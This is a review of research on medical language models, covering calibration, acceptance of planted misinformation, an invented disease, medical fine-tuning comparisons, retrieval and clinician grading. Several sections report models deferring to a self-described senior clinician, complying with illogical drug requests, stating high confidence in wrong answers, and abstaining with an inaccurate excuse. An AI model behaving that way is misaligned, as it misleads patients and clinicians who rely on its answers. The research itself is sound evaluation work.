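How researchers ask a model for its confidence also changes the percentage it gives. Omar had the models divide 100 points among the options, and GPT-4o was underconfident, with 63% average confidence and 73.8% accuracy. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for a single number, and the same model was overconfident, with 90.9% confidence and 78.4% accuracy. The two sets of questions differ, but not enough in difficulty to explain the 28-point gap in confidence.

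A model that is well calibrated in one area of medicine may not be in another. In Omar's test, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 70.9% in internal medicine and surgery to 84.4% in psychiatry, so the same confidence level could not match its accuracy in all three. GPT-6 Sol's expected calibration error also varied, from 0.084 on difficult published diagnostic cases to 0.146 on MetaMedQA.

For models that expose their probabilities, researchers can compare the model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to its chosen option. When the right answer was removed, LLaMA-3 8B stated 97% confidence on average but gave its choice a probability of only 28%. An even split among four options would be 25%, so the model had almost no preference despite its high stated confidence. GPT-4o's probabilities averaged 88%, slightly above its stated confidence, so they showed no additional doubt.

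Confidence can be measured by how often a model's repeated answers agree, which requires no access to its probabilities. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models each question about a medical image 20 times and measured agreement after grouping answers that meant the same thing. On average, agreement was better calibrated than the confidence percentages the models stated, but it was still far too high. Qwen3-VL-32B had 95% agreement but 65% accuracy. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and asking the models to reason first helped little or not at all.

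Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can reveal a guess that changes each time, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Agreement also wasn't always better than the model's stated confidence percentages at separating right answers from wrong ones. On open-ended questions, agreement had a higher AUROC than stated percentages for InternVL3-8B (0.76 against 0.61) but a lower one for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.64 against 0.71).

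Byun and colleagues then corrected the confidence values after the fact. Their simplest method, Platt scaling, takes questions with known answers and fits a curve that turns a raw confidence $s$ into a corrected one:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two fitted numbers. For stated percentages on open-ended questions, the expected calibration error of the mid-sized models fell from 0.419 to 0.042. But the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, and a doctor is no better able to tell which answers to distrust.

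A correction needs information beyond the model's confidence to change how its answers rank. Byun and colleagues added a score for how much each answer depended on the image, since a model that ignores the scan is probably guessing from patterns it learned in training. This raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight models.

Patients mostly have only a reply's wording to judge confidence by, which is the hardest signal to measure. Afrasyab had two independent clinicians read 50 replies to the shortened messages and decide whether each showed suitable caution. They agreed on 37. One approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%, while the four judging models approved between 66% and 84%. If the stricter clinician is right, models over-commit considerably more often than the automatic judgements suggest. None of these studies compared percentages, agreement and wording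 on the same answers, so there is no sound basis for ranking the three signals.

### False claims in hospital notes

A question can also contain false information. The largest medical test of this is *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the team used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

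Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted the false claim in about 32% of more than a million prompts. The rate was almost 47% when the claim appeared in hospital notes and 9% when it appeared in Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while the most susceptible model accepted 63.6% of the claims. Reuters says 20 models were tested, but Mount Sinai, where the study's leaders work, says nine.

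Eyal Klang, one of those leaders, concluded that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and Reddit posts is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two sources contained different claims. Models may have learned from the many public corrections of common myths during training, but no such corrections exist for a recommendation that a researcher invented for one discharge note. Part of the gap could therefore come from what the models had learned about each claim.

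Changing the prompt around the same material gives a cleaner comparison. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt came from a self-described senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. They accepted fewer under most of the other persuasive framings tested.

### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented a condition called bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). The preprints contained obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers said it was made up.

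By April 2024, chatbots were describing the invented disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a report in *Nature*, quotes Microsoft's Copilot calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

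In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

If confidence tracked the amount and quality of the evidence, four documents with obvious jokes in them should have produced very doubtful answers, but these answers showed little doubt. It is unclear whether the models had learned about the disease in training or found it by searching the web while answering. Search seems likelier because only a few months passed between the first posts and the answers. The fault would then lie in how the models judged the pages they fetched. The demonstration consists of a handful of conversations with products from 2024, so it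 gives no error rate.

People were fooled as well. According to Osmanovic Thunström, a peer-reviewed paper cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave the chatbots a more respectable source for it. *Retraction* (2026) is very probably about that paper. According to the notice, the editor withdrew Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's study of dark skin around the eyes on 30 March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The researchers disagreed with the decision.

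### Whether training for helpfulness is to blame

Many researchers suspect that post-training makes models overconfident. Developers reward answers that people rate as helpful, and people may well prefer answers that are confident and agree with them. GPT-4 was more poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this explanation, though OpenAI's test questions came from many subjects besides medicine.

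The most direct medical evidence concerns models' tendency to agree with users. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested whether models would go along with illogical requests about 50 drugs from a list of 550 common ones, each with a brand name and a generic name for the same substance. For example, a request might ask for a notice telling patients to avoid a brand-name painkiller and take its generic version as a safer alternative. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they had the knowledge to identify the request as illogical, so missing data can't explain those failures. The failures resemble the answers about chelation that Jia and colleagues got with a leading question.

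Helpfulness training is a plausible cause of this behaviour, but none of these medical studies compared the same model before and after it. Pretraining alone could also teach a model to accept a premise, because ordinary text that begins with a claim usually continues as if the claim were true. The results for hospital notes fit this explanation at least as well. The user wrote neither the discharge notes nor the Reddit posts, so training to please users doesn't explain why models were so much more likely to accept claims in the notes. Helpfulness training more easily explains why models defer to senior clinicians, although they could have learned that from medical writing too.

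If post-training can make models too ready to answer, it should also be able to make them less so. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for choosing "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. In one example, a Granite model was asked what the monitor on a vaccine vial indicates. It chose "I don't know" and gave missing context as the reason, although the question was complete and one of the options was correct. The model avoided an error, but its explanation wrongly attributed a gap in its knowledge to the question, and a patient who believed it would waste time looking for details to add.

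Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. Its post-training rewards probabilities that match how often the answers are right. On MetaMedQA, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho measured an expected calibration error of 0.063 for Jev and 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. Only 14% of Jev's errors had a probability of 90% or more, compared with 76% of GPT-6 Sol's.

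Yet this did not give a doctor more answers to rely on. Each model was right about 94% of the time on the half of its answers with the highest confidence. GPT-6 Sol matched Jev because it was more accurate to begin with. Jev also chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of the unanswerable questions. It gave an ordinary medical answer to 52 of the 100 questions about the imaginary organ.

Jev did worst on 915 difficult diagnostic cases taken from published reports. It was right in 59.8% of them, compared with 82.4% for GPT-6 Sol. Its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.645. Even in the one-sixth of cases where Jev gave its diagnosis a probability of at least 90%, about one diagnosis in four was wrong.

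## What medical and condition-specific training changes

If general-purpose models make clinical errors because their training data lacks medical text, further training on medical text should reduce those errors. Researchers can test this with the dozens of medically adapted models that developers have produced, but the results depend heavily on what they compare each model with.

### Comparing an adapted model with its own base

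Developers of medical models often report that their model outscores a well-known general one. The two may differ in size, age and original training data, so a higher score is weak evidence that the medical training helped. It is fairer to compare the medical model with the base model it was built from, because the two differ only in the added training.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of less informative comparisons. The developers of Clinical-Camel-70B compared it with GPT-4, which has a different design. Other researchers compared Meditron-70B, fine-tuned on an exam's training questions, with a version of Med42 that lacked that fine-tuning. An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), reviewed the original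 evaluations of nine medical models. Three included no comparison with the base model, and none included a test of whether the gain could be due to chance.

Prompts can also bias the result. Small changes in layout affect a model's score, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another. Tuning a prompt for the medical model and reusing it for the base model therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage. To avoid this, Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of 11 layouts and ten sets of worked examples. They compared the prompts on questions that didn't count towards the final score.

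They then measured the difference in accuracy on the same questions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{med}}(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{base}}(x_i)=y_i]\Bigr)$$

Here $f_{\text{med}}(x_i)$ and $f_{\text{base}}(x_i)$ are the two models' answers to question $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. If, out of 1,000 questions, the medical model alone answers 60 correctly and the base model alone answers another 45 correctly, the medical model's accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher.

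To test whether such a lead could be luck, the team drew a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 10,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the results. In the invented example, that range would be roughly −0.5 to 3.5 points, which includes zero, so the comparison would count as a tie.

The 2024 study tested seven medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat the general-purpose models they were built on in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. If the extra training had made no difference, chance alone would have produced about 2.5% wins and 2.5% losses. So some of the wins were probably real, but real losses were much more common. Only BioMistral-7B consistently improved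 on its base model, and both models scored fairly poorly.

Badly formatted answers can't explain most of the medical models' losses. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small and medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions and still give the right answer. Jeong and colleagues counted ambiguous replies as wrong, which could have penalized such models. But they got similar results when they restricted the models to producing only the letter of an option.

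The 2025 extension tested ten medical models and added questions about real clinical notes. The tasks included working out abbreviations and judging from a note whether the patient had asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity. On these tasks, medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with general-purpose models, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. Most of the medical models had trained largely on PubMed articles, exam questions or guidelines, which are very different from a doctor's notes.

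Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each task, to see which made the better starting point. The medical models had an average advantage of 1.6% on exam-style questions and no significant overall advantage on clinical notes. One likely reason is that the base models had already trained on much of the same material. Their developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check, but PubMed articles are freely available online.

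### Why more recent comparisons find gains

Warner and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in May 2026. They ran 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and compared them by weighted win rate across the tests. On benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 4B had a win rate of 0.378, against 0.321 for its base, Gemma 3 4B. MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for its base. The gains held across most of the benchmarks.

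In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (April 2026), Ren, Fan and colleagues tested 13 medical models with fewer than ten billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Twelve had a higher average score than the base models they were built on. BioMed-R1-8B improved most, from 51.5% to 61.3%. The exception was ClinicalGPT-R1, whose released weights seemed to be faulty.

The order of these results seems surprising, because newer general models start with more medical knowledge and so medical training should help them less than it helped older ones. The most likely explanation is a change in training methods. Most of the models in the 2024 study had further pretraining on articles and guidelines, or fine-tuning on question-and-answer data. Many of the later models also had reinforcement learning, or training on step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger general model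 such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

That makes it harder to credit the newer gains to medical knowledge. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about patients may improve because it has learned medical facts, because it has learned to reason before answering, or because it has copied a much larger model. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.552 in the Medmarks tests, against 0.500 for its base, but only Baichuan-M2 reasons before answering. To isolate the effect of the medical content, a developer would have to train a second copy of the base on an equal amount of reasoning about other subjects. Neither Warner and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues made that comparison.

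The reward used in training can also affect how readily a model guesses. Ren and colleagues report that AlphaMed, trained with simple rules that rewarded right answers to multiple-choice medical questions, learned to reason without any worked examples. If such a reward gives nothing for abstaining, a model could become more accurate but also more inclined to guess, for the reason Kalai and colleagues gave.

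The benefit of medical training also seems to depend on model size. In the Medmarks tests, MedGemma 4B's win rate was 0.057 higher than its base model's, and MedGemma 27B's was 0.041 higher. For AntAngelMed, which has 100 billion parameters, the paper reports a rise from 0.517 to 0.552 in one place but lists 0.487 and 0.489 in another, which is almost no change. Baichuan-M3, with 235 billion parameters, scored slightly below its base model, at 0.598 against 0.603. Medical training may add less to larger general models, but these four pairs can't settle the question because different developers made the models with different methods.

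Baichuan-M3 did better than its base model on open-ended tasks, with a win rate of 0.568 compared with 0.516. Other language models graded those answers, and the choice of grader can change a score a great deal. When Ren and colleagues changed only the grader for one model's answers to 500 health conversations, the score was 0.247 with GPT-4.1 and 0.420 with GPT-4.1 mini. Warner and colleagues used two graders for most tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

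Using a better general model often helped more than medical training did. In Ren and colleagues' exam tests, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0%, well above all 13 medical models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with half as many parameters, also beat them all, averaging 62.5%.

### One model, several verdicts

Medical training can improve a model's performance on one task and worsen it on another. MedGemma 4B is the best example because several teams have compared it with Gemma 3 4B. Google released MedGemma in July 2025 and published its own results in October 2026 in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues).

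| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing-exam questions | 52.4% right | 64.1% right | Sellergren and colleagues |
| Specialist-level questions from a source not used in training | 11.6% right | 14.2% right | Sellergren and colleagues |
| Average of eight question sets | 44.0% right | 51.6% right | Ren and colleagues |
| Choosing medicines for hospital patients | 23.7% right | 21.4% right | Ren and colleagues |
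| Choosing procedures for hospital patients | 50.4% right | 32.4% right | Ren and colleagues |
| Open-ended answers, rated by physicians | 18.5% inaccurate | 15.4% inaccurate | Sellergren and colleagues |

MedGemma gained most on the licensing questions, and its developers had trained it on other questions from the same collection. It gained only 2.6 percentage points on specialist-level questions from an unfamiliar source. Part of the larger gain may therefore reflect practice with that style of question. The training also lowered accuracy in a related subject, college biology, where MedGemma 4B scored 70.8% and Gemma 3 4B scored 77.8%.

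The 4B results are a cleaner comparison than Google's higher scores for the 27-billion-parameter version, which got 86.2% on the licensing questions against 74.9% for the base model. MedGemma's 27B score came with test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on each answer, and the published table doesn't list test-time scaling for the base model.

The two hospital tasks come from MR-Bench, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues built from the records of 1,000 admissions. In the first, the researchers hid part of a patient's prescription list and asked the model to pick the missing medicines from eight options. They selected many of the wrong options because those drugs interact dangerously with the missing ones. In the second, the model had to pick the procedures the patient underwent. In both, the right answer is what the hospital did, so a defensible alternative counts as an error.

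Results on these tasks depended more on the base model than on the medical training. All nine medical models built on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 improved, by 23% to 52% relative to their base models. Of the three built on Qwen 2.5, one improved slightly and two scored lower than their base models. HuatuoGPT-o1 has a version built on each family. The Llama version scored 37.3%, up from 28.5% for its base model, while the Qwen version scored 41.0%, up from 40.4%.

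Relative gains slightly exaggerate this contrast, because a rise of 8.8 points is 31% of the lower starting score but would be 22% of the higher one. Still, the Qwen version gained less than one point. Its base model may already have learned most of what the training could teach for this task. The weaker Llama base may also have improved partly by learning to handle questions with eight options and several right answers.

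No small medical model beat the untuned Qwen3-8B, which scored 43.6%. GPT-5 scored 64.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that training data made from exams and synthetic examples may not reflect the complexity of real hospital records.

### Where medical data helped most

If the missing-data explanation is right, training should help most where the base model's training data included little relevant text. Doctors' shorthand is one such area, and the results for adapted models that Jia and colleagues tested in May 2025 provide some support. MeLLaMA 13B, trained on notes from a US hospital, interpreted 84% of the 100 terms correctly, compared with 61% for its base model, Llama 2 13B. MeLLaMA did especially well on terms that are common in notes but rare online.

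This is strong evidence that the right text can fill a gap, but the test was unusually favourable. Jia and colleagues took the 100 terms from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database that was also part of MeLLaMA's training material. Doctors at another hospital may use different shorthand. The result is still useful for a hospital that trains a model on its own notes, because its situation would be much the same.

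Other medical models built on Llama 2 gained less. Meditron 70B and Clinical Camel 70B scored 81% and 80%, compared with 73% for their shared base model. Medical models built on Llama 3 did no better than their bases. OpenBioLLM 8B scored 64%, the same as its base, and OpenBioLLM 70B scored 80%, three points below its base.

It is unclear whether Llama 3 still needed clinical notes, because the developers of OpenBioLLM haven't disclosed their training data, which may have included some. Finding out would require training a Llama 3 model on the notes used for MeLLaMA. Jia and colleagues also used the same prompt for every model, whereas Jeong and colleagues found that using a separate prompt for each model can change the outcome.

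The effect is much larger for medical images. Sellergren and colleagues had models classify retinal photographs from EyePACS, a collection used in research on diabetic eye disease. Gemma 3 4B was right 14.4% of the time and MedGemma 4B was right 64.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, reached 27.7%. MedGemma's training data included part of EyePACS, so a small model trained on relevant examples easily beat a large one without that training.

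The benefit partly carried over to images from new sources. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that the developers had not used, MedGemma 4B scored 48.1 and its base model scored 32.6 on a measure that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. General web text describes pneumonia at length, but a model can't learn from it what fluid on a lung looks like in an X-ray. Medical training helps less with text questions because the base model has already trained on so much medical writing.

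Rare diseases might be another exception. Ren and colleagues tested models on ReDis-QA, a set of 1,360 multiple-choice questions about rare diseases. All nine medical models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 beat their base models. The best two scored 83.9%, compared with about 73% for the base models. Eight of the 13 medical models also beat Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.8% and was the best general model in this group on most of the other sets.

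We would expect that pattern if medical training filled gaps in knowledge of rare diseases, but it doesn't prove that the training did so. One of the two best models, Med42-v2, had trained on large collections of medical exam questions, which could have raised its score without teaching it much about rare diseases. Choosing a disease from a short list is also easier than naming it unprompted, the task that small models failed in Jiang and colleagues' study.

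### Hallucinations and omissions in medical models

A model can gain accuracy on exams and still invent facts in its answers. In a comparison of seven general-purpose and four medical models across seven tasks, the median rate of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. The medical models, which included MedGemma, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

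Those figures fairly indicate which group was safer on these tasks, but they don't show that medical training causes hallucination. The general group included some of the strongest commercial models of 2025, while the medical group included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which use much older and smaller base models. Differences in model size and age could explain the whole gap.

In the same research, physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge. Training on more text about a disease would not necessarily correct an answer that gets the sequence of a patient's symptoms and treatments wrong.

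The best available matched comparison comes from Google, which developed both models. Three physicians rated each answer from MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B to open-ended medical questions, and marked 15.4% of MedGemma's and 18.5% of Gemma's as inaccurate. With 130 questions, each model would have received 390 ratings, so the percentages correspond to about 60 and 72 inaccurate ratings. A difference of 12 could easily be chance. Sellergren and colleagues say the difference suggests a benefit and note that physicians may disagree in their ratings.

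They also cite an outside test in which models had to tell a correct medical answer from a plausible false one. On the hard questions, MedGemma 4B had a normalised score of 0.50, while its base model scored 0.09. Medical training can evidently make a model much better at spotting false answers it is shown, but the physicians' ratings suggest a much smaller reduction in the false answers it writes.

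In a study by Jia and colleagues, medically adapted models still did not reliably reject false premises in questions. When asked directly about disputed health claims, they supported the claim in 17% of their answers, compared with 10% for general-purpose models. With leading questions, the figures were 27% and 31%. Neither difference means much, because the two groups were built on different base models and the study used only 12 claims.

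Medical training doesn't eliminate omissions. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* analysed 11,909 errors that medical models made in open-ended answers. Missing key points accounted for 39.7% of them and invented content for 16.1%. In complex reasoning tasks, 858 of 891 errors were omissions. The analysis didn't compare the models with the same models before medical training, so it can't show whether that training made omissions more or less common. A multiple-choice exam would not detect these omissions.

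The matched comparisons also provide little evidence about confidence. Jeong, Ren and their colleagues measured accuracy. Medmarks includes MetaMedQA, which has unanswerable questions, but compares medical models with their bases using a combined win rate. A medical model could therefore beat its base in all these studies and still state the same high confidence in its remaining errors.

### Training on a single condition

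Condition-specific training might succeed where broad medical training does not, because the developer can choose material that covers one disease thoroughly. The matched comparisons above don't test this directly, because they involve broad medical training. A direct test would ask open-ended questions about one disease to two copies of a model that differ only in training on that disease.

MedGemma's results on retinal photographs come closest to showing the effect of condition-specific training. The task is narrow, the base model was very bad at it, and accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points after training that included relevant examples. But the training also covered X-rays, skin images, tissue samples and medical text, so the gain can't be attributed to the retinal examples alone. Recognising a visual pattern also has little in common with advising a patient.

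Jeong and colleagues also came close to testing condition-specific training. They fine-tuned medical and general-purpose models to detect a single condition, such as asthma, in a patient's notes, but they compared the two kinds of model after both had received this training. Across the note-based tasks, starting from a medical model made no significant difference. Sellergren and colleagues found that fine-tuning MedGemma, a medical model, can work better than fine-tuning the general-purpose Gemma 3, particularly when there is little training data. Both findings may be right, since having already learned related material helps a model more when it has few examples of the task to learn from.

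A direct test would be easy to set up for myasthenia gravis. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a general-purpose model on, say, 2,000 expert answers about the disease, and a second copy on 2,000 answers of the same length and style about asthma. The original model and both copies would then answer the same new questions about myasthenia gravis, with and without retrieval.

The asthma copy would help show whether the fine-tuning had taught facts about myasthenia or only a habit of listing danger signs. Habit would be the more likely explanation if both copies began to warn myasthenia patients about trouble breathing, and facts about the disease would be more likely if only the myasthenia copy did.

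Graders would need to look for omissions and wrong judgements as well as false statements, and to record how sure each answer sounded. They should also ask about related diseases, such as DOK7 congenital myasthenic syndrome, for which pyridostigmine is the wrong drug. Training on thousands of examples that link "myasthenic" weakness to pyridostigmine could strengthen the association that produces the wrong answer for the rarer disease. This prediction has not been tested here, but a developer who asked only about myasthenia gravis would miss any such harm.

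Broad medical training already has side effects of this kind. AlphaMed-8B beat its base model by almost 15% on average in Ren and colleagues' exam tests. On JMED, the only set of Chinese-language cases among them, it scored 29.4%, compared with 42.5% for the base model. The English results alone would not have shown this large loss within medicine.

### When fine-tuning adds new facts

Teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

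The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it became less accurate about facts outside the fine-tuning set, including ones it had previously got right. The relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{known}}\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unknown}}\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. The first slope was positive and the second negative. So each unknown fact that the model learned tended to lower its accuracy elsewhere.

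A plausible reason is that an example about an unfamiliar drug teaches the model the drug's dose but also rewards it for stating a dose that nothing in its earlier training supports. The model may then learn to state unsupported doses for other drugs too. Such training might make it easier to switch off the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though nobody has traced that mechanism in this experiment.

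Stopping training early limited the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples had a similar benefit. Neither remedy suits a developer who wants to add missing facts about a disease, because early stopping works largely by preventing the model from learning those facts, and removing the examples leaves them out of training.

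This experiment used trivia and one general-purpose model, so the size of the effect in medicine is uncertain. It also tested fine-tuning on short questions and answers. Further pretraining on a large body of text, in which each fact appears in many contexts, may work differently, and the results for MeLLaMA show that a model can learn a lot from hospital notes. But the experiment undermines the idea that fine-tuning on a disease can only help. This kind of training is least suitable when the model has never encountered most of the facts, which is also when the missing-data explanation gives the most reason to use it.

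The danger is smaller if the model has already stored the facts but often fails to recall them, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did with many facts from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on stored facts can make them easier for the model to use. A developer could therefore ask the base model each training question several times, fine-tune on the facts it sometimes gets right, and supply the rest another way.

### Supplying facts by retrieval

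Retrieval can also supply a missing fact, and it does so without rewarding the model for answering from memory. Kandpal and colleagues found that, on trivia questions, giving the model the right paragraph helped most with the rarest facts. Medical retrieval systems search sources such as drug databases, guidelines and collections of similar cases. Retrieval also lets a hospital check which document an answer came from, which it can't do when the model answers from its weights.

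If the model looked up the drug's label when the woman with myasthenia asked about antibiotics, it would find the warning about ciprofloxacin and would not need to have learned it in training.

Retrieval is less suited to her question about how to take pyridostigmine. The search would probably return a page on doses and stomach cramps. If that page doesn't mention that trouble swallowing is an emergency, the model may not mention it either. The developer could have the system also search for danger signs whenever someone asks about the disease, but then the answers would improve because someone had decided what patients need to be told. Fine-tuning on answers that always include such warnings might have the same effect.

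Retrieval doesn't guarantee sound judgement either. When the same woman writes that she is breathless lying down, a guideline on myasthenic crisis is useful only if the model applies it to her and tells her to seek help at once. Tests have found that medical retrieval can be less effective when a model has difficulty reconciling the documents with what it learned in training. Retrieval can also return false information, and the chatbots that described bixonimania had probably found the fake pages about it.

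Deciding when to search is also difficult. Ren and colleagues describe Med-Gemini, a Google system that searches only when its estimate of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. This saves time on easy questions, but the uncertainty estimate is least reliable when the model is confidently wrong. A model with partial knowledge of a disease may assign a high probability to a wrong drug, and the system would then skip the search that could have corrected the error. Developers could require a search every time for a list of high-risk subjects, such as drug safety in myasthenia.

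Training and retrieval can also work together. Self-BioRAG learned in training to produce special markers when it should look something up, and Deep-DxSearch learned searching and reasoning jointly. Training teaches such models how to find and use evidence, while the documents supply the facts. A developer who wants better answers about one disease could fine-tune on examples in which the model reads a guideline, applies it to a patient and states when the guideline has no answer.

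## How often experts find answers wrong or incomplete

Multiple-choice exams can't detect omissions, so researchers also ask clinicians to grade the answers that models write. Reported error rates range from under 3% to over 50%, and much of this spread comes from how researchers chose the questions and what they counted as an error.

### How clinicians grade an answer

Graders need a reference standard, which sets out what a good answer should contain. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) prepared one for each of 150 patient questions about the lungs and breathing. A panel of five clinicians listed the points a complete answer needed, the warning signs it had to mention and how soon the patient should get care. The panel finished these lists before any model answered, so the answers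 couldn't influence the standard.

Two respiratory physicians then scored every answer from 0 to 4 for accuracy and completeness, and separately from 0 to 3 for safety. An answer that explained a disease correctly but advised a routine appointment in an emergency could score well on the first scale but badly for safety. Advice to consult a doctor earned no credit if the main recommendation was wrong.

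A colleague removed the models' names and shuffled the answers, so the physicians didn't know which model had written which answer. This is called blinding, and it stops graders from favouring a product they like, although they may still recognise a model's style.

Two graders who approve nearly everything will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

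$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each of two graders approves 90% of the answers, chance produces 82% agreement, so agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Xiao and colleagues' physicians reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether an answer was clinically acceptable. A high kappa means the graders applied the standard in the same way, but the standard could still be wrong.

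Studies also differ in how well they separate accuracy from completeness. In *Assessing LLMs on IDSA Practice Guidelines*, which concerns a spinal infection, three orthopaedic specialists scored an answer's completeness only if most of them had rated its accuracy above poor, so the completeness scores leave out the least accurate answers. The top accuracy grade also required an answer to be complete, so the two scores overlap.

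### Severe errors in specialist consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed count of omissions. They built their benchmark, NOHARM, from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. They altered details to protect patients and added information where a case was too unclear to judge.

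To list what a model might recommend, the team had eight language models propose good and bad actions for every case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential), which produced 12,747 ratings. A model made a severe error if it left out an action rated 9 or recommended one rated 1, and all three physicians agreed that the potential harm was severe.

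In the December 2025 version, the team tested 31 models released over the previous year. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. The 76.6% figure partly reflects the list of actions the models could choose from, because omissions also made up 63.9% of severe errors when a simulated model chose at random.

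A mid-2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. It adds ten altered versions of each case, for a total of 1,100 test items. The share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. The revision and the earlier version used different models and grading methods, so the change in results isn't a trend.

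Wu and colleagues also scored a reference answer that offered only reassurance. It contained a severe error in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second, more than any model, so a patient with no other source of advice might be better off with a model. However, the two weakest models in the first version, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 severe errors in total, compared with 29 for the reassuring answer, so they were worse than nothing if one counts errors rather than cases.

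Doctors also leave out important actions. Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using ordinary reference sources but no AI. On NOHARM's safety score, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model included all the important actions more often than the physicians did, by 15.6 points.

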